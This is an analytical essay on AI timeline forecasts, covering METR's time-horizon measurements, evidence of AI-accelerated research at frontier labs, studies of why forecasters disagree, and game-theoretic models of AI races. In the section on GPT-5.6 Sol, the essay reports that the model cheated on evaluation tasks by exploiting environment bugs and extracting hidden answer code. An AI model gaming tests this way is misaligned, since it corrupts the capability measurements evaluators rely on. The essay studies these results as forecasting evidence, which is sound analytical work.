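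Companies can also benefit from claiming long timelines. A company that expects regulation can play down how soon its systems will be dangerous, either directly or through its lobbyists while its chief executive publicly warns of the danger. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused technology companies of a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory third-party audits in several states, Axios reported. A company's private requests to legislators may therefore be better evidence of what it expects than its speeches, though they also reflect its interests.

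Marketing does not easily explain all the warnings. Amodei called in September 2026 for developers to slow down, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. A slowdown would delay the products that marketing is meant to sell, but it could also protect leading companies from competitors, so supporting it is not purely a sacrifice. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, made a clearer sacrifice when he left Anthropic that month because he thought it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives.

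In a filing for its stock-market debut, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" its acceleration threshold. Investors can sue over false statements in such a document, which makes invention risky, but they can also sue over omitted dangers, so lawyers have good reason to mention anything that might happen. An outside group, METR, had also investigated. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), and Cotra read METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. But METR checked only the current pace, and the dates that Amodei gave the G7 leaders depend on how long that pace lasts.

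Independent forecasters have a stake too. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause in the same post as their forecast, and their group, the AI Futures Project, became known for a scenario called *AI 2027* and gains if that date proves right. Todd argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he has a reason to find the sceptics wrong. In their favour, the AI Futures Project published a later date in December 2025 even though that hurt its reputation, and Todd lists his own misses with numbers. The company leaders gave no probabilities at the G7 lunch, so nobody can score their remarks in the same way.

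## Why people who see the same evidence forecast differently

Interests explain part of the spread in forecasts. But people with no stake in the outcome also make very different forecasts from the same data, partly because the data are consistent with more than one forecast. The growth rate on the best-known measure of AI progress depends on the year in which the trend line begins. Estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research depend on which models the analyst counts. And two people who agreed on the current pace of progress could still disagree about whether that progress will cause further acceleration.

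### How METR estimates a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR introduced the measure in 2025, and researchers, engineers and businesspeople have shared METR's chart of it ever since. The AI Futures Project called the measure the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

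METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. Finally METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. In simplified form the curve is

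p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the task's length, h is the 50% time horizon and β controls how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with an eight-hour horizon has an 80% chance on a two-hour task and a 20% chance on a 32-hour one.

An eight-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people eight hours; agents usually finish them much faster. It doesn't mean that the AI can do a day of an experienced employee's job. The people METR times are new to each task, like a newly hired freelancer, and the tasks are self-contained, with success criteria that a computer can check. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they do much worse when a person judges the whole result than when a program runs tests on it.

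### One series, several growth rates

In January 2026 METR (2026) re-estimated its series with a larger set of tasks and published doubling times for three starting dates. The table also shows what each doubling time would imply if it continued. These projections start from Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025 with a horizon of 320 minutes, and count a month of work as 167 hours.

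| Trend line starts in | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon reaches one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6 times | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9 times | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 17 times | February 2027 |

The forecasters in this comparison have all seen the same evidence. A forecaster who thinks the "reasoning" models of 2024 began a new period of progress will fit the trend from that point. One who thinks developers were getting the early gains from a new training method will expect progress to slow again, and will prefer the longer series. Starting later also leaves fewer models to fit, and METR gave no confidence interval for its 88.6-day estimate.

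The choice of tasks also affects the measured trend. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with the old set of tasks and 131 days with the new one. When METR changed the tasks, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 and its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, so the line between them became steeper. METR considers the new set better but acknowledges that the two sets probably measure slightly different things.

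The newest models' scores depend on the longest tasks, whose lengths are the least certain. METR had human completion times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. In May 2026 it added a warning that values above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR has since tried to extend the range of its tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, reports results from a new round, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI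 evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Forecasters will focus on the exponential growth if they believe that skill at checkable work spreads to everything else, and on the other two results if they doubt it.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheats

In June 2026 METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and could not settle on a time horizon for it because the model cheated so often. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

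METR usually counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gave a 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no attempts left. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. The highest figure is about four and a half doublings above the lowest, which equals 13 months of progress on the fastest trend in the table and two and a half years on the slowest.

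The right rule depends on the question. A company that wants working software should count a cheat as a failure. A security agency might reasonably see extracting hidden code as a capability in its own right, though it doesn't prove that the model could have done 270 hours of work without cheating. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust.

METR still had to assess the risk, so it relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. This was sensible, but it meant that METR used the trend to help interpret a result that might have tested the trend. A forecaster who expected a sudden jump would therefore have had little reason to change their mind.

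### Benchmarks against work inside the laboratories

Outsiders had almost no figures on how AI performs at real research until September 2026, when OpenAI began publishing success rates for the tasks its researchers give to coding agents. The November update, *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

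In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses these figures to argue against the fast forecasts. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an adjustment in the agents' favour for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Horizons projected from benchmark scores are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Forecasters already knew that an expert familiar with a project may work up to ten times as fast as the outsiders METR pays, which would explain part of the gap. Even the full factor of ten would leave a threefold or fourfold gap.

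Naam also argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts required. In the published figures, the growth depends heavily on which success rate is used. When METR's curve is fitted through OpenAI's two success rates for March and its two for October, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes to about two and a quarter hours, doubling every five months. In the same fit, the 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16. This calculation is rough because it uses only four numbers, and the 80% figures lie outside the range those numbers cover. But it suggests how Naam and the AI Futures Project could both be describing the data correctly, since the agents got much better at long tasks while remaining unreliable at short ones.

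The usefulness of an agent that sometimes fails depends on how easily a person or another program can check its work. An agent that succeeds half the time is very useful if failures are obvious and it can try again, but much less useful if someone has to read everything it wrote. OpenAI's figures range from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

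Unlike a benchmark, OpenAI's data depend on which tasks researchers choose to delegate. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the update, notes that these choices may have changed as the models improved. The completion rates understate progress if researchers now delegate harder work, and overstate it if they have learned which tasks agents are good at.

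### When AI research speeds itself up

The argument for a fast takeoff depends mostly on the feedback loop in Bostrom's model, in which AI does the research that improves AI. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* says that, in some economic models, automating this research compresses many years of progress into months.

Whether the loop sustains itself depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and each doubling of its ability needs k times as much research as the one before. Each doubling also doubles the research the AI does in a month, so the next one takes k/2 times as long as the last.

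If k is 1.6, each doubling takes 80% as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, the second takes 4.8 and the third 3.8, and any number of doublings fits within 30 months. Real progress would eventually hit some limit, but it could go a long way before then. If k is 2.5, each doubling takes 25% longer than the last, so progress slows down. A moderate disagreement about k can therefore lead one person to expect an explosion and another to expect a burst of progress that tails off.

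The calculation assumes that AI does every part of the work. If people, or experiments that take weeks to run, still account for a tenth of the original research time, even infinitely fast AI can't make research more than ten times as fast. AIs doing research also have to share chips for experiments, so twice as many of them may produce much less than twice the progress. And somebody has to decide which experiments are worth running. The people interviewed at OpenAI mostly credited humans with the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, although one pre-training specialist said an agent had suggested important ones.

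Those who expect a fast takeoff think AI will take over the remaining steps soon. METR saw no evidence at Anthropic of significant bottlenecks over the following 12 months. But it had little confidence in this finding, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

### How much faster research has become

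Anthropic's figures look inconsistent at first. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research in August, up from under 1% in February, as rated by Anthropic's own models. In August, its public position was that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In October, staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive.

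These figures are more compatible than they seem. If the 26% of work that Claude led took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast. If half the work went 12 times as fast and the other half didn't change, research would go about 1.85 times as fast. Neither calculation describes how Anthropic really works, but both show how a large speedup on some tasks can lead to a modest one for the company.

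The staff figure deserves little weight anyway. It comes from quick Slack polls, and METR called the answers very weak evidence, as Infobae reports. METR had made the same complaint in May, when it reviewed the case on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey was little evidence of the level of risk.

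OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, which is a better question than how much faster the agents made them. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If a team's output were proportional to its headcount, the first answer would mean that agents made each remaining person about 1.7 times as productive. These answers are still hypothetical, since no team actually gave up the staff.

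Anthropic's August statement, "Not yet by a factor of 2", also sounded more certain than its private analysis. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of the report. The private version gave a central estimate of the speed-up just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. The August statement was accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean a speed-up of 1.3.

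The best estimate so far is METR's finding in November that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. That estimate is less certain than its confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 implies. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a blog summary of the assessment, reports that other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggested that either the estimate of Anthropic's earlier progress was off or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. Naam's explanation is that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the leaders.

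It is even less clear how much of the speed-up AI caused. METR guessed about 80%. It also thought other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, and that progress in the baseline years might have been unusually slow. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose work Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though they leave open how much AI contributed. METR's conclusion that training compute was not the cause could still be right if the money went to staff, data and experiments.

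OpenAI's figures show a much smaller change. The Russian report on its November update says that OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks. Epoch AI, which produces the index, puts the rate for the whole field at 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate was therefore about 17% higher than the field's, while the time that agents worked for each researcher rose elevenfold. The comparison is loose, since OpenAI's own earlier rate would be a better baseline than the field's. But one would expect a developer with a great many agents to speed up only slightly if other parts of the research were limiting progress.

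Claims that AI progress has sped up by some multiple also depend on the scale used to measure it. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units the way a thermometer does, so a one-point gain does not always mean the same amount of improvement. Suppose a model's scores in three successive years are 1, 2 and 4. The yearly gain rises from 1 to 2, so on this scale progress has doubled in speed. On a scale that records the logarithm of the same scores, the two gains are equal and progress is steady, although both scales rank the models in the same order. "Twice as fast" therefore means twice as fast on a particular index, and someone who distrusts that index cannot tell from it whether the danger is growing faster.

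Nearly all of these figures also rely on a laboratory's measurements of itself. OpenAI estimated its own success rates, Anthropic's models rated Anthropic's work, and METR used data that Anthropic supplied. The figures can still be right, and only the developers could have collected them. But the two companies measured different things, so a government can't tell which is ahead by comparing OpenAI's 46% with Anthropic's 26%.

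### Why readers of the same report moved by different amounts

Forecasters all read METR's November assessment in the same week, which made it close to a natural experiment. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a much smaller speed-up than it reported. METR's own team had not expected a substantial one either, according to thezvi, who barely changed his own view because he had already believed what the companies said about their pace.

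The readers who changed their views most had relied more on public models. According to thezvi, the scores of those models are compatible with a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no other change in pace, and the acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are added. Anthropic had earlier estimated the speed-up at 1.7 in its documentation for Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released.

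These readers, then, had disagreed partly because some information was private and partly because they differed in how much they trusted the people who had it. Publishing the scores removed the first cause and made the second matter less, since readers no longer had to take the company's word for the trend.

### Studies of the disagreement

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether long discussion would bring the two sides together, and it published the results in 2024. It recruited 11 experts in the field who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The participants exchanged arguments and looked for questions whose answers, by 2030, would most change their minds.

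At the start of the project, the median worried participant gave a 25% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.1%. At the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. The worried side's odds were about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and about 210 times at the end.

One of the most informative questions they found was whether an independent evaluator would conclude by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer should close only about 5% of the gap. The two sides were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried participants 40%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery. Much of the dispute was therefore about timing, with the sceptics expecting the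 danger to arrive much later.

The forecasts are now three years old, and AI has since advanced faster than most panels expected, so some of the sceptics may have changed their minds. The more durable finding is that neither side could name a near-term observation that would move its forecast most of the way to the other side's.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the source of such disputes in what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI. They used language models to break down the guests' arguments into conclusions and premises, including unstated premises. They sorted the premises into five kinds: current facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions and values. The models then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments and identified where they conflicted. A conflict counted as a root if settling another conflict would not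 resolve it.

On existential risk, the models compared 9,182 pairs of arguments and classified 82% as contradictory. Claims about cause and effect made up 40% of the roots of disagreement and forecasts 26%, both well above their share of all premises. Facts made up 19%, about half their share of all premises, and values made up 11%. In one pair, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treated human extinction as unacceptable and agreed about what the technology could do at the time. They differed over whether AI would improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure.

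If that pattern holds between developers and governments, sharing more facts will resolve only a minority of their disagreements. But the study probably understates how much facts matter. The guests were talking on a podcast, not exchanging confidential test results, so they couldn't dispute facts that none of them mentioned. The interviews also run from 2018 to 2026, and a guest in 2019 had never seen a modern model. Because the guests discussed danger rather than dates, the low share for definitions, about 4%, is weak evidence about timelines, where changing the definition can move a forecast by decades.

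Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments ask experts to show whether they differ about facts, models or values, instead of pressing them for consensus. Koçak and colleagues make a similar case. They intend their method to help people watching the argument, and doubt that it would bring the disputants to agree.

### Texts that opponents wrote together

Opponents have had more success agreeing on what would follow if one side were right. In late 2025, members of the AI Futures Project published a statement of common ground with the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. The AI Futures Project had written a scenario in which AI research accelerates sharply in 2027. Kapoor and Narayanan thought anything like that was unlikely, and *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay, argues that AI will spread through society gradually, as electricity did.

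Both sides agreed that if strong AGI arrived and companies deployed it soon, it would not be a normal technology, but that until then AI would behave much like one. They also agreed that existing benchmarks would probably saturate before long, that nobody had worked out how to align AI with human intentions, and that governments should build their ability to follow what the industry is doing. Both thought a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one.

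Someone who puts the chance of a runaway takeoff at 5% and someone who puts it at 50% can both want an early warning system without changing their forecasts, because building one takes little effort compared with the harm it might prevent. A pause is harder to agree on, since those who pause give up a great deal even if the danger never appears.

Staff at rival companies can also write together. In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, co-wrote a paper on the possibility of an intelligence explosion with the researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and others. Such a paper can show what both companies are willing to say without either learning more about the other, because writing it doesn't require them to share unpublished figures.

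### How much of the gap shared data could close

Developers could settle much of the argument about what AI can do today by sharing test results and agreeing on how to score them, neither of which would reveal how to build a better model. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all published success rates for the same kinds of task, broken down by task length and month, readers could see whether the length of task that models complete 80% of the time has stayed at a few minutes. Agreed rules for scoring cheating would stop the same test from producing estimates of both 11 hours and 270 hours.

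Disagreement about the present pace of progress is harder to resolve by sharing evidence. According to ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish defended Anthropic's redactions to METR's report by saying that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would give other developers a roadmap. Publishing the redacted evidence would help outsiders, but METR had seen it and wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's remained very unsure what to make of it. METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up of 1.3 or of 3. Ten years of progress at the old pace would take almost eight years at the first rate and a little over three at the second. Full disclosure would leave most readers about as uncertain as METR, which is better than guessing but still allows very different forecasts.

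Takeoff depends on what happens after the data end. A year of faster progress is compatible with a k of 1.6 and with a k of 2.5. Forecasters can distinguish the two by watching whether each doubling takes less time than the last as AI does more of the work, but if doublings do speed up, the evidence will arrive when takeoff is already under way. Forecasts of catastrophe require still more assumptions, and the 2024 study found that even a well-chosen test result would be expected to close about a twentieth of the gap in those forecasts.

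Partners could learn more from the data they do share if each first wrote down what it expected to see. Greenblatt had given a numerical estimate of the year's speed-up before METR published its own, so everyone could see that he had been wrong and roughly by how much. A partner that gives no number can claim that almost any result fits what it already believed.

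## Models of a race in which capabilities are hidden, private or public

Sharing test results would help partners agree about what AI can do today, but it could also change how carefully they work. A developer that learns it is two months behind a rival may shorten its safety tests to catch up, while one that learns it is too far behind to catch up may stop racing. A joint risk assessment that relies on shared capability information therefore has to account for how sharing affects the risk. In the best-known model, a race is safest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A later model suggests that rivals who know their own capabilities should usually reveal them, unless a tiny lead is enough to win.

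### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

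A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, which is enough to overtake any rival if μ is 0.5 but seldom enough if μ is 10.

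Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own. They solve the model for three levels of information.

In the no-information case, no team knows any capability, even its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be. All teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than losing to an equally careful rival, so its expected gain is εse/μ. But the chance of disaster also rises by ε in the races it would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(en). If μ is at least en, every team takes full precautions.

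**Private information.** Each team knows its own capability x but not its rivals'. It wins if all the others are weaker, which has probability (x/μ)^(n−1). A weak team has little to lose from cutting safety, because the extra danger matters only if it wins. Weighing the better chance of winning against the extra danger, as before, gives a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Even the strongest possible team is no safer than it would have been under no information, because stronger teams use part of their advantage on precautions. This brings the teams' scores closer together, so a small cut in safety overtakes more rivals.

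**Public information.** Every team knows every team's capability, and only the gap Δ between the top two matters. If the leader's safety is s, the runner-up can win only by setting its safety just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, and letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore lets the leader win as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader sets s to Δ/e, or to 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

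Averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have gives the probability of disaster:

| What teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en) if μ < en; otherwise 0 |
| Their own capability | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nμ/((n+1)(en − e + 1)) if μ < en − e + 1; otherwise (en − e + 1)^n / ((n+1)μ^n) |
| Every capability | Δ/e | 1 − μ/(e(n+1)) if μ < e; otherwise 1 − μ/(e(n+1)) + (μ − e)^(n+1) / (e(n+1)μ^n) |

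Suppose two teams have maximum enmity (n = 2, e = 1) and μ = 1. With no information, both choose a safety level of s = 1/2, so the risk is 50%. With private information, each team sets its safety at half its capability. The stronger team has an average capability of 2/3, so the winner's average safety is 1/3 and the risk is 67%. With public information, the leader's safety equals the gap between the two teams' capabilities, which also averages 1/3, so the risk is also 67%.

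At μ = 2, teams with no information take full precautions and the risk is zero. The stronger team's capability averages 4/3, so average safety under private information is 2/3 and the risk is 33%. The gap between the teams also averages 2/3, but it exceeds 1 a quarter of the time, and safety is capped at 1. Average safety under public information is therefore 7/12, and the risk is 42%.

| Teams | Enmity e | μ | No information | Private | Public |
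|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 10 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

When μ is large, private information is dangerous only if every team is weak, which is rare, and rarer with five teams than with two. Danger is more common with public information because it arises whenever the top two teams are close in capability. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, a harm that comes from knowing something true.

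The last row of the table shows that public information can also be safer than private. Halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 doubles the safety a leader can maintain under public information, from Δ to 2Δ, because the runner-up is more willing to let it win. Under private information, safety rises by only a third, from x/2 to x/1.5. In the formulas, public information is safer for any number of teams whenever enmity is below 1 and μ is no greater than e. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to share what they know when capability matters little and enmity is low, and to keep it private otherwise. They add that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build the trust they need to reach an agreement.

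### The jump at the finish line

Much of the danger in this model comes from the assumption that the highest score always wins, however small the lead. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the result as a cliff in the payoffs. If two evenly matched teams both take full precautions, either one can turn an even chance of winning into a certainty by cutting its safety by a hundredth of a per cent. Its rival then has the same reason to cut a little further, and so on until neither takes any precautions. In the formula for public information, s is likewise 0 when Δ is 0, even if enmity is very low.

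The cliff also helps explain why ignorance looks so safe. A team that doesn't know how strong its rival is can't tell whether a small cut in safety will put it ahead, so the cut raises its chance of winning only slightly. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only ignorance makes the winner uncertain. If research also involves luck, the winner is uncertain even when all capabilities are public, so secrecy makes less difference.

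Once the cliff is gone, a team has to weigh the chance of winning against the chance of disaster. The post derives a condition for two teams. Moving resources from safety to speed pays only if

(relative fall in the chance that the team's AI is safe) / (relative rise in its chance of winning) < (share of expected value it loses if the rival wins instead)

Suppose a small cut in safety lowers the chance of a safe AI by 5% and raises the chance of winning by 10%. The team gains from the cut only if a rival's victory would be worth less than half as much to it as its own. A careful rival makes the cut less attractive, because that rival's victory is less likely to end in disaster. One commenter adds that even a team that comes second could capture a lot of value, which would further narrow the gap between winning and losing.

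In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) make the related objection that information does harm in the earlier model because the teams know exactly what they must do to outdo each other. Nobody yet knew what building transformative AI would require, so they expected information about rivals to be more helpful in practice, at least in the short term. This argument is somewhat weaker now that developers have plans with target dates for automating AI research, though they may not know whether those plans will work.

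### Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's model

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, replaced the cliff with a slope. Two states race for a dangerous military technology, and they have capabilities, safety levels and enmity (now written η) as before. But the state with the higher score no longer wins for certain. If its lead is d, its probability of winning is

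p = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × d))

This is a logistic contest function, and m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0, each state has a 50% chance of winning whatever the states do. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 88% if m is 20. In the limit as m grows, the leader always wins and the model reduces to that of Armstrong and colleagues.

The case of two states that know they are exactly tied shows how much difference the slope makes. If one cuts its safety by ε, its chance of winning rises by about mε/4. Each state balances this gain against the added danger by choosing a safety level of 2/(mη), up to a maximum of 1. With maximum enmity, both take full precautions as long as m is 2 or less. Their safety falls to 50% at m = 4 and to 10% at m = 20. In the earlier model, the same two states would take no precautions.

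Revealing capabilities reduces competition between states that turn out to be far apart, because the laggard has little hope of winning and the leader can be careful with little risk of losing. But it also leads states that turn out to be close to cut safety to gain an edge. Which effect is larger depends on m.

When capabilities are public, the danger comes mainly from close rivals. When each state knows only its own capability, the danger comes from weak states, which cut safety because they expect their rival to be stronger, even if the rival is too far ahead for this to help. As m falls, luck matters more, first in close races. At m = 6, a state with a lead of 0.1 wins only 65% of the time, but one with a lead of 1 still wins more than 99% of the time. In the public race, close rivals therefore quickly become more careful, because they know that cutting safety gains them little. States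 respond more slowly in the private race, since their rival may be far above or below them. Once m is low enough, the public race is safer than the private one.

For the values that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot (μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9), public information becomes the riskier condition only when m exceeds 6. This threshold is specific to those values. At the same μ and enmity, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of about 49.5% for both private and public information.

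In a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that "there is no information hazard unless the race is highly decisive". This revises the earlier result's comparison between private and public information, although complete ignorance is still at least as safe as private information in their model. But a developer that has tested its own systems can't forget the results, so its practical choice is whether to tell its rivals.

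Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. A laggard may run dangerous tests too, so they make overall safety a weighted average of both sides' precautions. Each side then suffers less of the harm from its own carelessness and takes fewer precautions. With no information and maximum enmity, two states whose precautions count equally choose half the safety level they would if only the winner's counted, unless they would have taken full precautions anyway. Knowing a rival's rank would then matter less to a joint risk assessment than knowing how it runs its tests.

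The evidence for applying the model to AI is thin. In their summary, Emery-Xu and colleagues note that leading laboratories regularly published capability results while still investing heavily in safety, contrary to the earlier model's predictions. But the laboratories may have had other reasons to invest in safety, and frontier companies now publish less. Nobody has measured m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest inferring it from how confident the racers are, since states that expect rapid and certain progress probably believe that a little more effort will decide the race. They also warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own.

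Beliefs about m are probably connected to beliefs about takeoff. A developer that expects AI research to speed itself up may think that a two-month lead will decide the race, while one that expects gradual progress may think the same lead will hardly matter. If the two learned that they were nearly level, the first might cut its safety tests and the second might not react. Both models assume that all players share the same view of how the race works, so they don't cover partners who disagree about takeoff. Such partners might benefit from comparing their views on how much a small lead matters before they exchange results that show who is ahead.

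### The German bomb and other misjudged rivals

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, to show how uncertainty about a rival can favour speed over safety. American leaders feared that Germany would build a bomb first. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and privately urged the government to delay so that scientists could do more calculations and tests. The project team showed that this was improbable, but Teller and others remained worried until after the first test, Trinity. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein, from a 1947 issue of *Newsweek*, as saying that if he had known Germany would fail, he "would have done nothing for the bomb".

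This fits the case in which private information is worst. The Americans were far ahead but didn't know it, so they took risks suited to a close race. Better information might have led them to take fewer risks. But Einstein regretted helping to start the project, not how carefully other people ran it. Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite Daniel Ellsberg, a former American nuclear planner, who noted that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it became clear that Germany would lose the war. By then the project no longer depended on the fear that had helped to start it.

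The same programme shows how a race can become more decisive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb. It then raised spending sharply, to 0.4% of GDP by 1944. Sharing results openly did little harm in 1939, but it could have been much more dangerous by 1942.

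Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example of a misjudged gap is the race for intercontinental missiles. The US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds as early as 1959, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that factories were making them "like sausages". In 1961 the United States, which had 40 missiles, learned that the Soviets had four. It had built more than 1,000 by 1965, so most of its build-up came after it discovered the mistake. The false estimate may have helped to start the build-up, but it can't explain why the United States continued it.

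A disclosure can alarm a rival instead of reassuring it, as the Soviet launch of the satellite Sputnik did in October 1957. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority because the government underestimated Soviet progress. Once the launch showed that the Soviets were ahead, he sped the programme up, and an American satellite reached orbit about four months later. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were behind in a laboratory race chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead.

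### Whether rivals can stay silent

Both race models fix in advance who knows what, but real rivals choose what to reveal. A developer that is far ahead may want others to know it so that they stop competing. If every strong developer discloses its position, rivals start to infer that those who stay silent are weak, and developers that would prefer secrecy can no longer hide how capable they are.

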